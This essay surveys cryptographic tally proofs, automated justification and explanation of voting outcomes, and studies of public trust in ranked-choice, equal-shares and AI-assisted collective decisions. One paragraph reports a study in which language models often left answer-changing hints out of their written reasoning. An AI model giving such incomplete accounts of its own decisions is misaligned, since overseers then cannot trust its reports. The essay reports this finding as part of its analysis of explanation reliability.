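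On a Scantegrity ballot, marking a candidate reveals a short code printed in invisible ink. Voters can write the code down and later check that it appears in the public record. The code doesn't show how they voted, because only a secret table links codes to candidates. Before the election, officials publish a commitment to the table, which keeps the table hidden but prevents them from changing it. Afterward they have to prove that the hidden table is consistent and produces the announced totals.

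Zeeperio breaks this proof into 16 conditions. One is that every entry in the column of marks is 0 or 1. Officials encode the column as a polynomial Mark(X), which takes the column's values at n agreed points. If every value is 0 or 1, then

V(X) = Mark(X) × (Mark(X) − 1)

is zero at all n points. The points are chosen so that this happens exactly when V(X) is a multiple of Xⁿ − 1. Officials therefore commit to Mark, V and the quotient Q. Only then does a random number ζ get fixed, and the checker tests whether V(ζ) = Mark(ζ) × (Mark(ζ) − 1) and V(ζ) = Q(ζ) × (ζⁿ − 1). Two different polynomials agree at so few points that a false column has almost no chance of passing.

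A laptop needs just under five hours to produce the whole proof for 100,000 ballots and five candidates. The proof is only kilobytes long, and a program on the Ethereum blockchain can check it for less than 30 dollars, however many ballots there are.

Voters can confirm without any expertise that their own code is in the record, but they depend on other people for the rest. Enough voters have to check their codes, and someone has to test a sample of printed ballots to make sure the codes are next to the right candidates. The method also relies on a secret number that its creators had to destroy, since anyone who knew it could forge proofs. More than 140,000 people and programs helped generate it, and the proofs are safe if at least one of them deleted their part. Few citizens could judge any of this for themselves, so the proof alone would probably not satisfy the German court, although the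 paper ballots might.

Zeeperio's main design covers contests in which each voter picks one candidate. For ranked ballots, *Verifiable homomorphic tallying for the schulze vote counting scheme*, by Haines, Pattinson and Tiwari, describes a method that adds up encrypted ballots and decrypts only the total, with zero-knowledge proofs that the ballots were valid and the decryption correct. *Secure Order Based Voting Using Distributed Tallying* (2022) instead splits each ballot into pieces and gives them to several talliers, who compute the result together without seeing any ballot. Voters have to trust the talliers not to pool their pieces.

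Cryptography also offers a way around the lack of short Kemeny certificates. The coNP result concerns certificates that establish the answer with certainty. A cryptographic proof like Zeeperio's shows only that somebody ran a stated computation correctly, unless they broke the cryptography. Organizers could in principle search every possible ranking and publish a few kilobytes of evidence that they found none better than the one they chose. But they would still have to complete the search, and proving a computation takes far more work than running it. Malhotra and colleagues compare their specialized method with an earlier one built from general-purpose tools, which could handle only about 150 ballots in similar time on a single processor core.

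### What cheap AI-written proofs change

Until recently, formal verification was too laborious for most election offices. AI models have made it much less work. For example, Claude models helped Peters put the three-voter hardness proof into Lean, and he has since begun a library of machine-checked hardness proofs with their help. A proof checker like Lean applies the same test whoever wrote the proof, so people can be confident that the theorem follows from its assumptions without having to trust the AI model.

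The same models can help people who can't program. A losing candidate could ask one to write a counting program and run it on the published ballots, then ask a competing company's model to do the same. This would weaken the premise that most people can check only simple procedures. Defenders of simplicity could answer that people who ask a machine to check a result haven't checked it themselves, and the German court's reasoning suggests that the court would agree. This answer is especially strong when citizens rely on an AI company's models to check a collective decision about how those models should behave.

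Making proofs easier to produce also doesn't help with a profile that has no short certificate, because an AI model can't write a short proof where none exists. People would still have to agree on the formal definition of the rule. An AI model might well have noticed that two passages of the New South Wales specification conflicted, and could have proved a program correct for either one, but lawmakers or a court would still have had to decide which passage matched the intent of the law.

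## Generating explanations of a collective decision

A proof that officials counted correctly doesn't give the losers a reason to think the rule's winner ought to win. When STV elects Decline from the original nine-voter profile, a supporter of Warn could accept every line of the certificate and still ask why Warn lost. Peters, Procaccia and colleagues (2020) write in *Explainable Voting* that a record of the algorithm's steps lets people verify the count but probably won't give them confidence in the decision. Several research groups have therefore tried to generate arguments for an outcome from principles that people already accept.

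### Deriving an outcome from shared principles

*Automated Justification of Collective Decisions via Constraint Solving* (Boixel and Endriss, 2020) defines a justification as a set of general principles, called axioms, and a list of particular cases of those principles that leave only one possible outcome.

Suppose one voter ranks Answer, Warn, Decline and another ranks Warn, Answer, Decline. Both accept three principles:

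- If every voter prefers x to y, then y must not win (unanimity).
- It doesn't matter who cast which ballot (symmetry between voters).
- Renaming the alternatives renames the winners and changes nothing else (symmetry between alternatives).

Counting ties, there are seven possible outcomes. Unanimity excludes the four that include Decline, because both voters prefer Answer to it. Swapping the names Answer and Warn exchanges the two ballots, and since it doesn't matter who cast which, the profile stays the same. Answer and Warn must therefore both win or both lose, which leaves only a tie between them.

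Boixel and Endriss also require that the audience accept the principles and that the list of cases contain nothing superfluous. At least one voting rule must satisfy all the principles, since contradictory principles would "justify" any outcome.

Justifying a single winner in a larger group often takes a further principle called reinforcement. If two separate groups would each choose some of the same winners, those shared winners should win when the groups vote together. This is enough to justify Answer in the nine-voter cycle, where four voters rank Answer, Warn, Decline, three rank Decline, Answer, Warn, and two rank Warn, Decline, Answer. Split them into three groups:

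1. Six voters, two with each ranking. Every alternative is in the same position as the others, so all three should tie.
2. One voter with Answer, Warn, Decline and one with Decline, Answer, Warn. If the latter had ranked Decline, Warn, Answer, the two ballots would be exact opposites and all three alternatives should tie. That voter actually puts Answer one place higher, and the extra support should break the tie in Answer's favor.
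3. One voter with Answer, Warn, Decline. A lone voter's favorite should win.

Answer is the only winner that all three groups share, so it should win overall. The Borda and Kemeny rules also elect Answer, but this argument doesn't require computing scores or searching through rankings.

### Searching for a justification

Boixel and Endriss find justifications with constraint solvers, programs that look for values satisfying a list of conditions. The computer creates one variable for every profile that some or all of the voters could produce, whose value is the set of winners for that profile. Each case of each principle becomes a constraint, and another constraint rules out the official outcome. If no values satisfy all the constraints, the official outcome follows from the principles.

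The solver next looks for a minimal unsatisfiable subset, a set of constraints that cannot all hold at once but could if any one were dropped. Removing the added constraint from this subset leaves the explanation.

With n voters and m alternatives, there are (1 + m!)ⁿ − 1 profiles to consider. That is 342 for three voters and three alternatives, but about 153 billion for eight voters and four alternatives. In the smaller case, Boixel and Endriss's program took 5 to 30 minutes to find all the justifications for one outcome.

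*A Graph-Based Algorithm for the Automated Justification of Collective Decisions* (Nardi, Boixel and Endriss, 2022) presents a program that avoids writing out most of these constraints. It begins with the cases that involve only the actual profile. If those aren't enough, it adds cases that link this profile to others, one step at a time. It also uses shortcuts for common patterns of argument, such as the one for the two-voter group above, where raising one alternative breaks a tie between opposite ballots. For 762 profiles with four voters and four alternatives, the shortcuts cut the total time from about 22 hours to under 40 minutes.

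The table gives results for profiles sampled from real preference data. With four alternatives, the program gave up after three steps outward.

| Voters | Alternatives | Profiles with a justification | Average time | Longest time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 180 of 180 | 0.5 seconds | 9 seconds |
| 12 | 3 | 180 of 180 | 1.2 seconds | 26 seconds |
| 5 | 4 | 133 of 180 | 7 seconds | 41 seconds |
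| 8 | 4 | 161 of 180 | 57 seconds | 8 minutes |

These sizes suit a hiring committee. In *Automated justification of collective decisions*, Endriss (2022) announced an online version for small examples, with a survey where visitors could rate the justifications.

Going much further by general search looks difficult. In *On the Complexity of Finding Justifications for Collective Decisions*, Boixel and de Haan (2021) proved that even when the input lists every case of every principle, deciding whether a justification exists is complete for Σ₂P, a class that most theorists believe is harder than NP. If the input states the principles compactly, as people would, the problem is NEXP-hard, so no polynomial-time algorithm can solve it, whether or not P equals NP. An outcome can thus be much harder to explain than to compute. Finding a Borda winner takes only addition, but searching for principles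 that justify it could take too long to be practical.

### How long an explanation has to be

A method designed for one voting rule can skip the search. *Arguing about Voting Rules* (Cailloux and Endriss, 2016) gives an algorithm that justifies the Borda outcome of any profile. The algorithm combines small profiles with obvious winners into one that has the same majority margins as the original, much as the argument for Answer did with its three groups.

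Cailloux and Endriss imagine a program that presents such an argument as a conversation. It would show a person part of the profile, ask whether they agree about who should win there, and go on to the next part. If the person disagreed, it could try another argument. This might become tedious. In their own example, two voters rank four alternatives, one as a, b, d, c and the other as c, b, a, d. Borda gives a tie between a and b, and justifying that tie takes 16 steps, some of which involve four imaginary copies of each ballot.

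Peters and colleagues found that explaining an outcome of the Borda rule takes a number of steps roughly proportional to m², the square of the number of alternatives. The table of majority margins has one independent entry for each pair of alternatives, and the explanation has to rebuild it from simple profiles. If it used too few profiles, some other voting rule could be consistent with every step and still elect a different winner. They proved that almost every profile needs an explanation this long when there are many voters. Plurality needs only about m steps, because its table has one count per alternative.

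Adding voters barely lengthens an explanation, since it mostly changes the numbers written above each ranking. Peters and colleagues produced an explanation for more than 3,000 ballots from the 2009 mayoral election in Burlington, Vermont, that was barely longer than one for eight voters. The number of alternatives affects length much more, because ten alternatives form 45 pairs and 300 form 44,850. Peters and colleagues discuss a system that uses the Borda rule to choose among hundreds of charities that could receive a food donation, and they call an explanation of quadratic length a "nonstarter" for it. A different set of principles might allow shorter explanations, because Borda winners depend on only one score per alternative, but they knew of no suitable set.

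The number of steps isn't the only thing that makes an argument hard to follow. A minimal unsatisfiable subset lists the cases that matter but doesn't put them in order. Boixel, Endriss and de Haan (2022), in *A Calculus for Computing Structured Justifications for Election Outcomes*, arrange them as a tree. In their example, three organizers choose between Earth and the planet Kepler-452b for a song contest, and two of them prefer Earth. The proof begins by supposing that Earth is not the sole winner. One of Earth's supporters, voting alone, would elect Earth. The other two organizers disagree, so the tree branches:

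- If those two elect Earth alone, reinforcement makes Earth the winner for all three, which contradicts the starting assumption.
- If their winners include Kepler-452b, symmetry requires that they include Earth too. The planets then tie, and reinforcement again makes Earth the sole winner for all three.

Every branch ends in a contradiction, so Earth must win. A reader can follow one branch at a time, but the whole tree can grow exponentially with the number of voters and alternatives.

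### Pointing to the votes that decided it

Shorter explanations are possible if people accept the voting rule and only want to know which parts of the ballots produced the result. *Explaining Tournament Solutions with Minimal Supports* (2025) looks for a small set of head-to-head results that guarantees the winner whatever the other results are. Under the Copeland rule, Warn wins the original nine-voter profile because it beats both Answer and Decline. The contest between Answer and Decline doesn't affect who wins, so the explanation can leave it out.

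In *Abductive and Contrastive Explanations*, Contet, Grandi and Mengin (2024) apply the same idea to Borda and similar rules. They find that the smallest explanations get shorter as the margin of victory and the agreement among voters increase. A close result in a divided population therefore needs the longest explanation, and people are also most likely to dispute such a result.

A contrastive explanation instead gives a small change that would have produced a different winner. Under plurality, Answer wins the original profile with four votes to Decline's three, and Decline would have won if one of those four voters had chosen it. Such an explanation is easy to understand, but it doesn't show whether Answer deserved to win.

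Another approach explains a complex voting rule by approximating it with a simpler model. In *Learning to Explain Voting Rules*, Kang, Han and Xia (2023) train decision trees to predict the winners under Kemeny, Schulze and other complex rules. A decision tree reaches its prediction through a series of simple questions about the profile. The trees are accurate and small enough to read, but a tree can predict the wrong winner for a given profile. Even when the prediction is correct, the tree's questions are not the steps the rule used to choose the winner.

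### Whether explanations change people's minds

In 2022, Sharadhi Suryanarayana, David Sarne and Sarit Kraus tested explanations of ranked votes in experiments with more than 600 people. They compared arguments written by crowd workers with arguments generated by a program from features of the profile, such as the alternatives' scores. The explanations made people more satisfied with the outcome and more willing to accept it when their least favorite alternative had won. The program's explanations did about as well as the crowd workers' on both measures, and were better at reducing the belief that another alternative should have won.

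That is encouraging for automated explanation, since the people who most need a reason are those who lost. But the experiments measured how people felt about an outcome, and a persuasive argument for a bad outcome could have the same effect. Organizers who want people to judge a decision well, not merely accept it, would also have to test whether a good explanation helps people spot a wrong winner.

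*Explainability in Mechanism Design* (2022) surveys related systems outside voting, including one that tells people why a schedule doesn't satisfy their preferences. Losing voters may want the same kind of explanation, based on their own ballot instead of the whole profile.

### Explanations written by language models

A language model can write an explanation in seconds, but how reliable the explanation is depends on how the reason was found. In Trace-CS, a 2025 system for explaining university course schedules, a logical solver finds why a schedule includes one course and not another, and a language model puts the answer into plain English. *Constraint Reasoning and Large Language Models Join Forces* (October 2026) also combines the two, to give contrastive explanations for real-world optimization software. The same approach would suit voting. A program could check each step of a justification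 before a language model reworded it, though someone would still have to check that the rewording kept the meaning.

A model that finds the reason by itself may give one that is true but irrelevant. Suppose officials use the Kemeny rule on the nine-voter cycle and ask a model why Answer won. The model could reply that Answer had the most first choices, four out of nine. But Answer had the same four first choices in the original profile, where the Kemeny rule elects Warn, so they can't be the reason. Officials can test an explanation by changing the ballots in a way that should matter if the explanation is right, running the rule again, and checking whether the winner changes as expected.

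The test is harder to apply when a language model also makes the collective decision, as the Policy Writer did in the experiments of Anthis and colleagues, because there is no separate rule to compare with the explanation. Models' accounts of their own decisions can also leave out what influenced them. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic added hints about the answer to test questions and examined the cases where a hint changed the model's answer. In those cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning only 25 percent of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 39 percent. Both models are now old, and the questions weren't about combining preferences. Still, the result is a reason to test an explanation by varying what people told the model, rather than trust it because it sounds sensible.

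### Good arguments for rival winners

The main objection to all these methods is that someone can often argue persuasively for more than one outcome. Cailloux and Endriss give a profile that shows this clearly. Using the option names from earlier, three voters rank Answer, Warn, Decline and two rank Warn, Decline, Answer.

The case for Answer takes one step. It beats each of the others three to two, and many people accept the principle that a Condorcet winner should win. The case for Warn, which wins under Borda with 7 points to Answer's 6, takes longer but uses only principles that have already appeared:

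1. Take one voter of each kind. If the first had ranked Answer, Decline, Warn, the two ballots would be exact opposites and all three alternatives should tie. That voter actually puts Warn one place higher, so Warn should win.
2. Take the other three voters and add two imaginary ones with opposite rankings: Decline, Answer, Warn and Warn, Answer, Decline. Opposite ballots cancel, so adding them shouldn't change the result. Three of these five ballots form a perfect cycle, in which everything ties. The other two are the ballots of the two-voter example, where Answer and Warn tie. So Answer and Warn should tie among the three real voters.
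3. Warn is the only winner that both groups share, so it should win overall.

An official who wanted either winner could publish one of these arguments and say nothing about the other.

Boixel and Endriss reply with a theorem that no single set of principles can justify two different outcomes for the same profile. If one did, any rule satisfying those principles would have to elect both outcomes at once. No rule can do that, and their definition of a justification excludes sets of principles that no rule satisfies. In the example, the argument for Answer relies on the Condorcet principle and the argument for Warn relies on reinforcement. H. Peyton Young and Arthur Levenglick proved in 1978 that no voting rule satisfies both for all profiles.

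The theorem helps only if organizers choose their principles before they see the ballots. Peters and colleagues recommend that organizers promise people certain principles in advance, then use the explanation to show that the outcome follows them. But principles strong enough to determine the outcome for every possible set of ballots amount to a voting rule, so people who reject the rule will probably reject one of the principles. The NeurIPS (2020) reviewers of *Explainable Voting* argued at length about how appealing the principles were and whether the results could have much effect on explainable AI.

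Boixel and Endriss also suggest that a group could rank sets of principles by how convincing they are, and settle each decision with the most convincing set that gives an answer. Abramowitz and Mattei (2025), in *Axiomatic Choice*, show how this can mislead people. Suppose a group elects the Condorcet winner when there is one and the Borda winner otherwise. When there is no Condorcet winner, the group might tell a supporter of the Borda rule that "the Borda rule" chose the winner. That is false, because the group would have ignored the Borda scores if the ballots had produced a Condorcet winner. Abramowitz and Mattei call this counterfactual deception. It harms someone who wanted the group to follow the Borda rule, but not someone who only wanted the Borda winner to win this time.

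The argument for Answer in the nine-voter cycle would mislead people in the same way if the officials had used the Kemeny rule, because the argument relies on reinforcement for winners, which that rule violates on other profiles. The risk grows when software gives each person an explanation based on principles that person accepts, since the explanations may imply different rules. People could discover the inconsistency by comparing what they were told, or by keeping the explanations of several decisions.

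Explanations can be ambiguous even when nobody disputes the winners. *Explanation Systems for Approval-Based Multiwinner Voting* (2026) studies elections in which voters approve as many candidates as they like and several win seats. Its explanations measure each voter's influence by giving them an imaginary budget and showing how much of it goes toward each winner. The same set of winners usually fits many such budgets, so two people with identical ballots could seem to have unequal influence only because of how the software works. The paper therefore requires that voters in symmetrical positions get symmetrical budgets and payments.

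Rival arguments are less of a problem before a decision than after it. Boixel and Endriss describe colleagues who take straw polls during a discussion to see which proposals they could justify, and from which principles. Cailloux and Endriss propose software that presents arguments against principles as well as for them. Their example against the Condorcet principle, based on an argument by Peter Fishburn, has 101 voters and nine alternatives. One alternative, w, beats every other by 51 votes to 50, so the principle selects it, but nobody ranks it first and 50 voters put it sixth or last. Another, a, is the favorite of 50 voters, and nobody puts it below fifth. Someone who thinks a should win has a reason to doubt the Condorcet principle, and can say so before the group adopts a rule based on it.

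## Whether people understand voting rules, and whether that affects trust

The argument for simple rules is that people trust a decision when they understand the procedure behind it. If that is right, they should trust complicated rules less, and explaining a rule should increase their trust in it. The evidence supports this only weakly. Many people accept rules they can't explain, and winning or losing often affects their trust more than the counting method does.

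### Filling in the ballot and knowing how it counts

Voters in a ranked-choice election need to know how to rank several candidates, but they can fill in the ballot correctly without knowing how officials eliminate candidates and transfer ballots. In most US surveys, people rate their own understanding, and many surveys cover only how to fill in the ballot.

Donovan, Tolbert and Gracey (2019), in *Self-Reported Understanding of Ranked-Choice Voting*, surveyed voters in cities with ranked-choice voting and cities with plurality voting. According to New America's *The Voting Experience*, 61 percent in the ranked-choice cities found the instructions very easy to understand, compared with 73 percent in the plurality cities. Older voters in the ranked-choice cities reported less understanding of both the instructions and the election system. Donovan and colleagues found little difference by race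 or ethnicity in those cities, and more educated voters reported understanding more.

The age difference didn't appear in New York. *Demographic differences in understanding and utilization of ranked choice voting* (2022) reports a survey that asked voters some of the same questions during the city's 2021 election. New Yorkers reported more understanding than voters elsewhere, with no systematic difference by race or age, though understanding still varied with education. People of color were less likely to say they had ranked several candidates. In an exit poll of 1,662 New York voters, commissioned by groups that campaign for ranked-choice voting, 95 percent found the ballot simple to complete and 78 percent said they understood the system extremely or very well.

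IVN's *9-in-10 Portlanders Understood How to Fill Out Their Ranked Choice Ballot* reports a similar result from Portland, Oregon, which elects its council by STV with several seats per district. The experts in Griffith made mistakes about how STV transfers surplus votes. The Portland answers were about filling out the ballot, so they don't show how many voters could have explained a surplus.

Self-ratings are also hard to verify. New America points out that because ballots are secret, researchers can't check whether someone who claims to understand the system cast a valid ballot.

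People do worse when surveys test their knowledge directly. Germans have had two votes in national elections since 1953, one for a local candidate and one for a party, and the party vote largely determines how many seats each party gets. Germany's highest court wants citizens to be able to check the count without expert knowledge, but surveys have typically found that only about half of voters know which vote matters more for the parties' strength. Germans have still generally accepted their election results for decades.

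### Mistakes on the ballot

Ballots reveal some misunderstandings that voters don't report. Stephen Pettigrew and Dylan Radley examined ballot records from US ranked-choice elections in 2023. In a typical contest, 4.8 percent of voters made at least one marking error, such as skipping a rank or giving two candidates the same rank. Many of these ballots still counted, because the counting program can pass over a skipped rank. But officials were about ten times as likely to reject a vote for an improper mark in a ranked-choice contest as in other contests.

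Some communities may lose more votes this way than others. Francis Neely and Jason McDaniel found that in San Francisco, voters in precincts with more Black residents more often gave several candidates the same rank. Donovan and colleagues measured what people said about their own understanding, so the two findings don't necessarily conflict. Precinct figures can't show which residents made the mistakes.

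A badly designed ballot can cause distrust that has little to do with the voting rule. *Voter Satisfaction with Ranked-Choice Voting* describes an experiment that randomly gave people either a single-choice ballot or one of five ranked-ballot designs. Participants found the ranked ballots slightly less simple, but no more confusing. Only one design, a grid with poor instructions, made people significantly less confident that their votes would be counted correctly.

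### Whether an explanation wins people over

Supporters of ranked-choice voting often promote it by explaining how votes transfer. Anthony, Kimball and colleagues tested that explanation in a large 2021 national survey and found that it did not increase support (*Support for Ranked-Choice Voting across Race and Partisanship*).

*Ranked Choice Voting is an Acquired Taste* describes an experiment that gave one group a single sentence about how to vote under each rule and gave another group a few more sentences about how votes are counted. Seventy-eight percent preferred the single vote, and age was the strongest predictor of how people rated the rules.

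These experiments are a limited test of the argument for simplicity. A few sentences of explanation can't teach much, and most Americans have never used ranked-choice voting. The experiments also measured whether people liked the rule, while the argument is about whether they trust its results. Someone can dislike ranked-choice voting and still believe that officials counted the votes honestly.

### Winners, losers and what leaders tell them

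Political scientists use the term losers' consent for the willingness of people on the losing side to accept a result. It can fall sharply even when the voting rule is simple. After the 2020 US election, the Pew Research Center found that 94 percent of Joe Biden's voters thought the elections had been run well, but only 21 percent of Donald Trump's voters agreed. After Trump won in 2024, 93 percent of his voters and 84 percent of Kamala Harris's thought the elections had been run well.

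In both 2020 and 2024, nearly every state gave all its electors to the candidate with the most votes there, so a change in the rule can't explain why Trump voters' confidence rose by 72 points. Losing can't fully explain their low confidence in 2020 either, because most of Harris's voters still trusted the process after she lost. Trump told his supporters that the 2020 election had been stolen, whereas Harris conceded in 2024.

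In 2019, Peter Esaiasson and colleagues reported a large number of experiments that varied how a decision was made and whether people liked the outcome. A fair procedure made people somewhat more willing to accept the decision, but getting the outcome they wanted had a much larger effect.

Complexity can still give a losing candidate something to attack. In 2018 the Maine congressman Bruce Poliquin led by about 2,000 first choices, which would have won him a plurality count, but he lost by about 3,500 votes after transfers from eliminated candidates. He went to court and complained that nobody could inspect the counting software, which he called artificial intelligence. The judge rejected his challenge.

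### Equal shares, a harder rule in real use

Participatory budgeting, in which residents vote on how to spend part of a city's budget, offers a real-world test of a more complicated rule. Most cities fund the projects with the most votes until the money runs out, which researchers call the greedy rule. The Method of Equal Shares instead gives every voter an equal part of the budget and funds a project only if its supporters can pay for it together.

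Suppose ten residents have 10,000 francs to spend, or 1,000 each:

| Project | Cost | Supporters |
|---|---|---|
| Playground | 9,000 | Residents 1–7 |
| Benches | 3,000 | Residents 1–6 |
| Garden | 2,000 | Residents 7–10 |
| Concert | 2,000 | Residents 7–10 |

Under the greedy rule, the playground wins with seven votes, and too little money remains for any other project. Residents 8, 9 and 10 get nothing. Under equal shares, the playground's seven supporters have only 7,000 francs between them, so it loses. The benches win because six people can pay 500 francs each, and the garden and concert win because their four supporters can each pay 500 francs per project. Everyone gets something, but the project that 70 percent of residents wanted has lost, and 3,000 francs are left over. Cities can use up such remainders by raising every voter's share a little at a time and recounting, as long as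 the winning projects still fit the real budget.

The rule is quick to compute. Explaining to seven people why three less popular projects beat theirs is harder.

The Polish town of Wieliczka used equal shares in 2023 to spend a million zloty on environmental projects. In Radio Kraków's *W Wieliczce startuje Ekologiczny Budżet Obywatelski "Zielony Milion"*, the computer scientist Piotr Faliszewski told residents that the cheaper a project was, the fewer votes it needed, so anyone who wanted an expensive one had to persuade many people.

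Residents could check part of this against the published results, *Wieliczka Zielony Milion 2023* (2023). Ten cameras to catch people dumping litter cost 5,000 zloty and had 720 supporters, or about 7 zloty per supporter. A project to reduce the number of stray animals cost 100,000 zloty and had 583 supporters, or about 172 zloty per supporter. The table also lists an "effective" vote count for each project, which is lower than the actual count if some supporters had already spent too much of their share on other projects.

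According to *Wieliczka Zielony Milion ("Green Million") 2023*, an analysis on the method's own website, equal shares greatly reduced the percentage of voters with no influence on the outcome and avoided shutting out projects in the south of the municipality, as the greedy rule would have done. This is evidence about who benefited, but not about whether residents thought the result was fair. The Swiss city of Aarau tried to measure perceived fairness with surveys.

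### What Aarau's voters thought

Aarau also used equal shares in 2023. Its 1,703 participants, who included foreign residents and teenagers, each distributed ten points among at least three of 33 projects. *Fair Voting Methods as a Catalyst for Democratic Resilience* (Pournaras, 2025) reports that 17 projects won, compared with the seven that the greedy rule would have funded. The third and sixth most popular projects were expensive and lost, which made room for 12 cheaper ones.

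The organizers explained the rule beforehand at meetings and online, with pictures of a small worked example. Afterward they published a table of each project's points and cost, and maps comparing the districts that won funding under each rule. *Upgrading Democracies with Fairer Voting Methods* (Pournaras, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) reports that 45 percent of respondents considered equal shares the fairer method in a survey before the vote, and 89 percent did in a survey afterward.

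This result is weaker evidence for equal shares than it looks, because the two surveys asked different questions. In the first, people saw an imaginary vote with five voters and five projects, while in the second they saw the real result. Two of the three outcomes offered in the second survey also came from versions of equal shares, which may have helped the method. Only 808 people answered the second survey, compared with 3,593 for the first, and they may have been the ones who had enjoyed taking part.

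Understanding doesn't explain the change well. After the vote, 53 percent said they understood how the method had picked the winners. Once people had seen the outcomes, explaining each method did not significantly change which one they chose. People who preferred the greedy rule still found equal shares complicated after the explanation. Only 41 percent agreed that it was fair for some projects to lose to others with fewer votes, which suggests that many people liked the overall result without accepting the principle that produced it.

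Pournaras and colleagues found that having supported a popular project that lost was one of the most useful predictors of whether someone changed their preferred method after seeing the outcome. People who moved toward the greedy rule tended to be dissatisfied and to have few of their own choices among the winners. But Pournaras reports that voters who didn't win also preferred equal shares overall and found it fairer.

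*Designing Digital Voting Systems for Citizens* (Yang, Hausladen and colleagues, 2023) reports a laboratory experiment in Zurich in which 180 students voted on 24 imaginary projects. The students then saw a greedy outcome and an equal-shares outcome, labeled only "Method A" and "Method B". On a five-point fairness scale, they rated the greedy outcome 2.99 on average and the equal-shares outcome 3.61.

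The researchers next divided the students into three groups and gave each group a different explanation:

| Explanation | Fairness of equal shares before (−2 to 2) | After |
|---|---|---|
| How each method works | 0.54 | 1.03 |
| How many of their choices individual voters got | 0.63 | 0.80 |
| How the money was divided among districts and types of project | 0.64 | 0.97 |

Explaining how the methods work raised the fairness rating of equal shares the most, although only 49 percent of those who received the explanation said they understood that rule well, compared with 87 percent for the greedy rule. The greedy rule's fairness rating barely changed, from 0.11 to 0.16. So people considered the rule they understood better to be less fair. This is the most direct evidence here against the idea that a rule must be simple for people to think it fair.

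The study is also evidence that explanations help, but it has limitations. Every group received an explanation, so the experiment can't show how much ratings would have risen if the students had just thought about the question again. The participants were students voting on imaginary projects, so they had nothing at stake. Dominik Peters, who co-wrote the study, also helped invent equal shares.

Yang and colleagues did find a promising sign for losers' consent. Students who got more of their own choices from the greedy rule rated its outcome as fairer. Under equal shares, there was no significant link between getting more of their own choices and rating the outcome as fairer.

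*An Empirical Analysis of Participatory Budgeting in Amsterdam* (2023) applied the greedy rule and equal shares to 35 votes in the city. Equal shares improved results for the least satisfied voters but lowered average satisfaction, and the researchers found it harder to explain than the greedy rule.

### When an algorithm or an AI system combines the views

Few experiments have tested whether people accept collective decisions made with AI. One of the closest early tests was a 2016 study by René Kizilcec of 103 students in an online course who graded one another's essays. An algorithm combined the grades after adjusting for graders who were too harsh, too generous or unreliable. Some students saw only their final grade, others also read how the algorithm worked, and a third group saw the original grades as well.

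Students who got the grade they expected trusted the system about equally in all three groups. Those who got a lower grade than expected trusted it less, unless they had read the explanation of the procedure. Also showing students their original grades removed that benefit, perhaps because they could see that some classmates had graded them higher. People may care about the procedure mainly when it has just disappointed them, which could be why explaining ranked-choice voting to a general audience has little effect.

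Other studies compare AI with human decision-makers. In a 2020 experiment with 572 people, Christopher Starke and Marco Lünich described European Union policies as the work of politicians, an AI system or both together. Participants tended to see decisions by AI alone as illegitimate. They rated the process and results of joint decisions about as highly as those of politicians' decisions, but thought citizens had more say under the existing arrangement. Andreas Jungherr and Adrian Rauchfleisch surveyed 1,850 Germans and found them less willing to join a public discussion run by AI than one run by people. In the study by Anthis and colleagues, people who had been through such a process rated being represented by an AI as almost as fair as speaking for themselves.

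These experiments provide little evidence on whether it matters which organization runs the system. It probably does, since few Americans in Anthropic's survey trusted AI companies to make decisions about AI. A fair test would describe the same aggregation method to everyone and vary only the operator, for example an AI company, an election office or a university.

### Trusting a decision that was fixed in advance

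Fulay, Ravi and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Collective Decisions*, directly studied people who lose a vote. They asked 181 Americans to vote on three proposals about work, such as raising the minimum wage to $30 an hour, and then told every participant that the group had decided the opposite of whatever they had chosen.

The researchers had about half the participants first speak with an AI interviewer for 45 minutes about their lives and opinions. Separately, they showed about half the participants a display of the people interviewed, arranged by how strongly a language model predicted they would support each proposal. These participants had to look at three people with different views, and could hear recordings of them describing their experiences.

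The interview made people feel more heard, by about half a standard deviation, but didn't significantly increase their trust. The display raised trust by 0.71 standard deviations and people's sense that they understood the decision by 0.77. Its effect on their willingness to go along with the decision was smaller, at 0.34, and less certain. Among people who had given an interview, the display raised trust by only about 0.18. Fulay and colleagues suggest that those people felt more invested and so reacted more strongly to losing.

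Fulay and colleagues argue that losers' consent depends more on a fair process than on the outcome. Esaiasson and colleagues found nearly the opposite. The experiment by Fulay and colleagues shows that a display can make losing easier to accept, but because no participant won, it can't show whether the display matters as much as winning would have.

To make the display agree with the announced decision, the researchers chose which people each participant saw. Supporters of a higher minimum wage saw a crowd that mostly opposed it, and opponents saw a crowd that mostly supported it. In interviews afterward, one participant who had not seen the display called the process "rigged". Some who had seen it also suspected that the percentages "were not real", but one was reassured by hearing their own recording among the profiles. The suspicious participants were right, and the presence of a real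 recording was no evidence that the result was real.

The researchers had a good reason to stage the decisions, since they wanted to study people who had lost. But because the decisions were staged, the display increased trust in a result that didn't warrant it. Trust is warranted only if people would trust the process less when something had gone wrong. To measure that, an experiment would need to include both honest and rigged counts and check whether participants could tell them apart. None of the experiments described here did this.

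In a real election in Oakland, the wrong candidate was declared the winner, and even voters who knew exactly how instant-runoff voting works would have had no reason to doubt the result.
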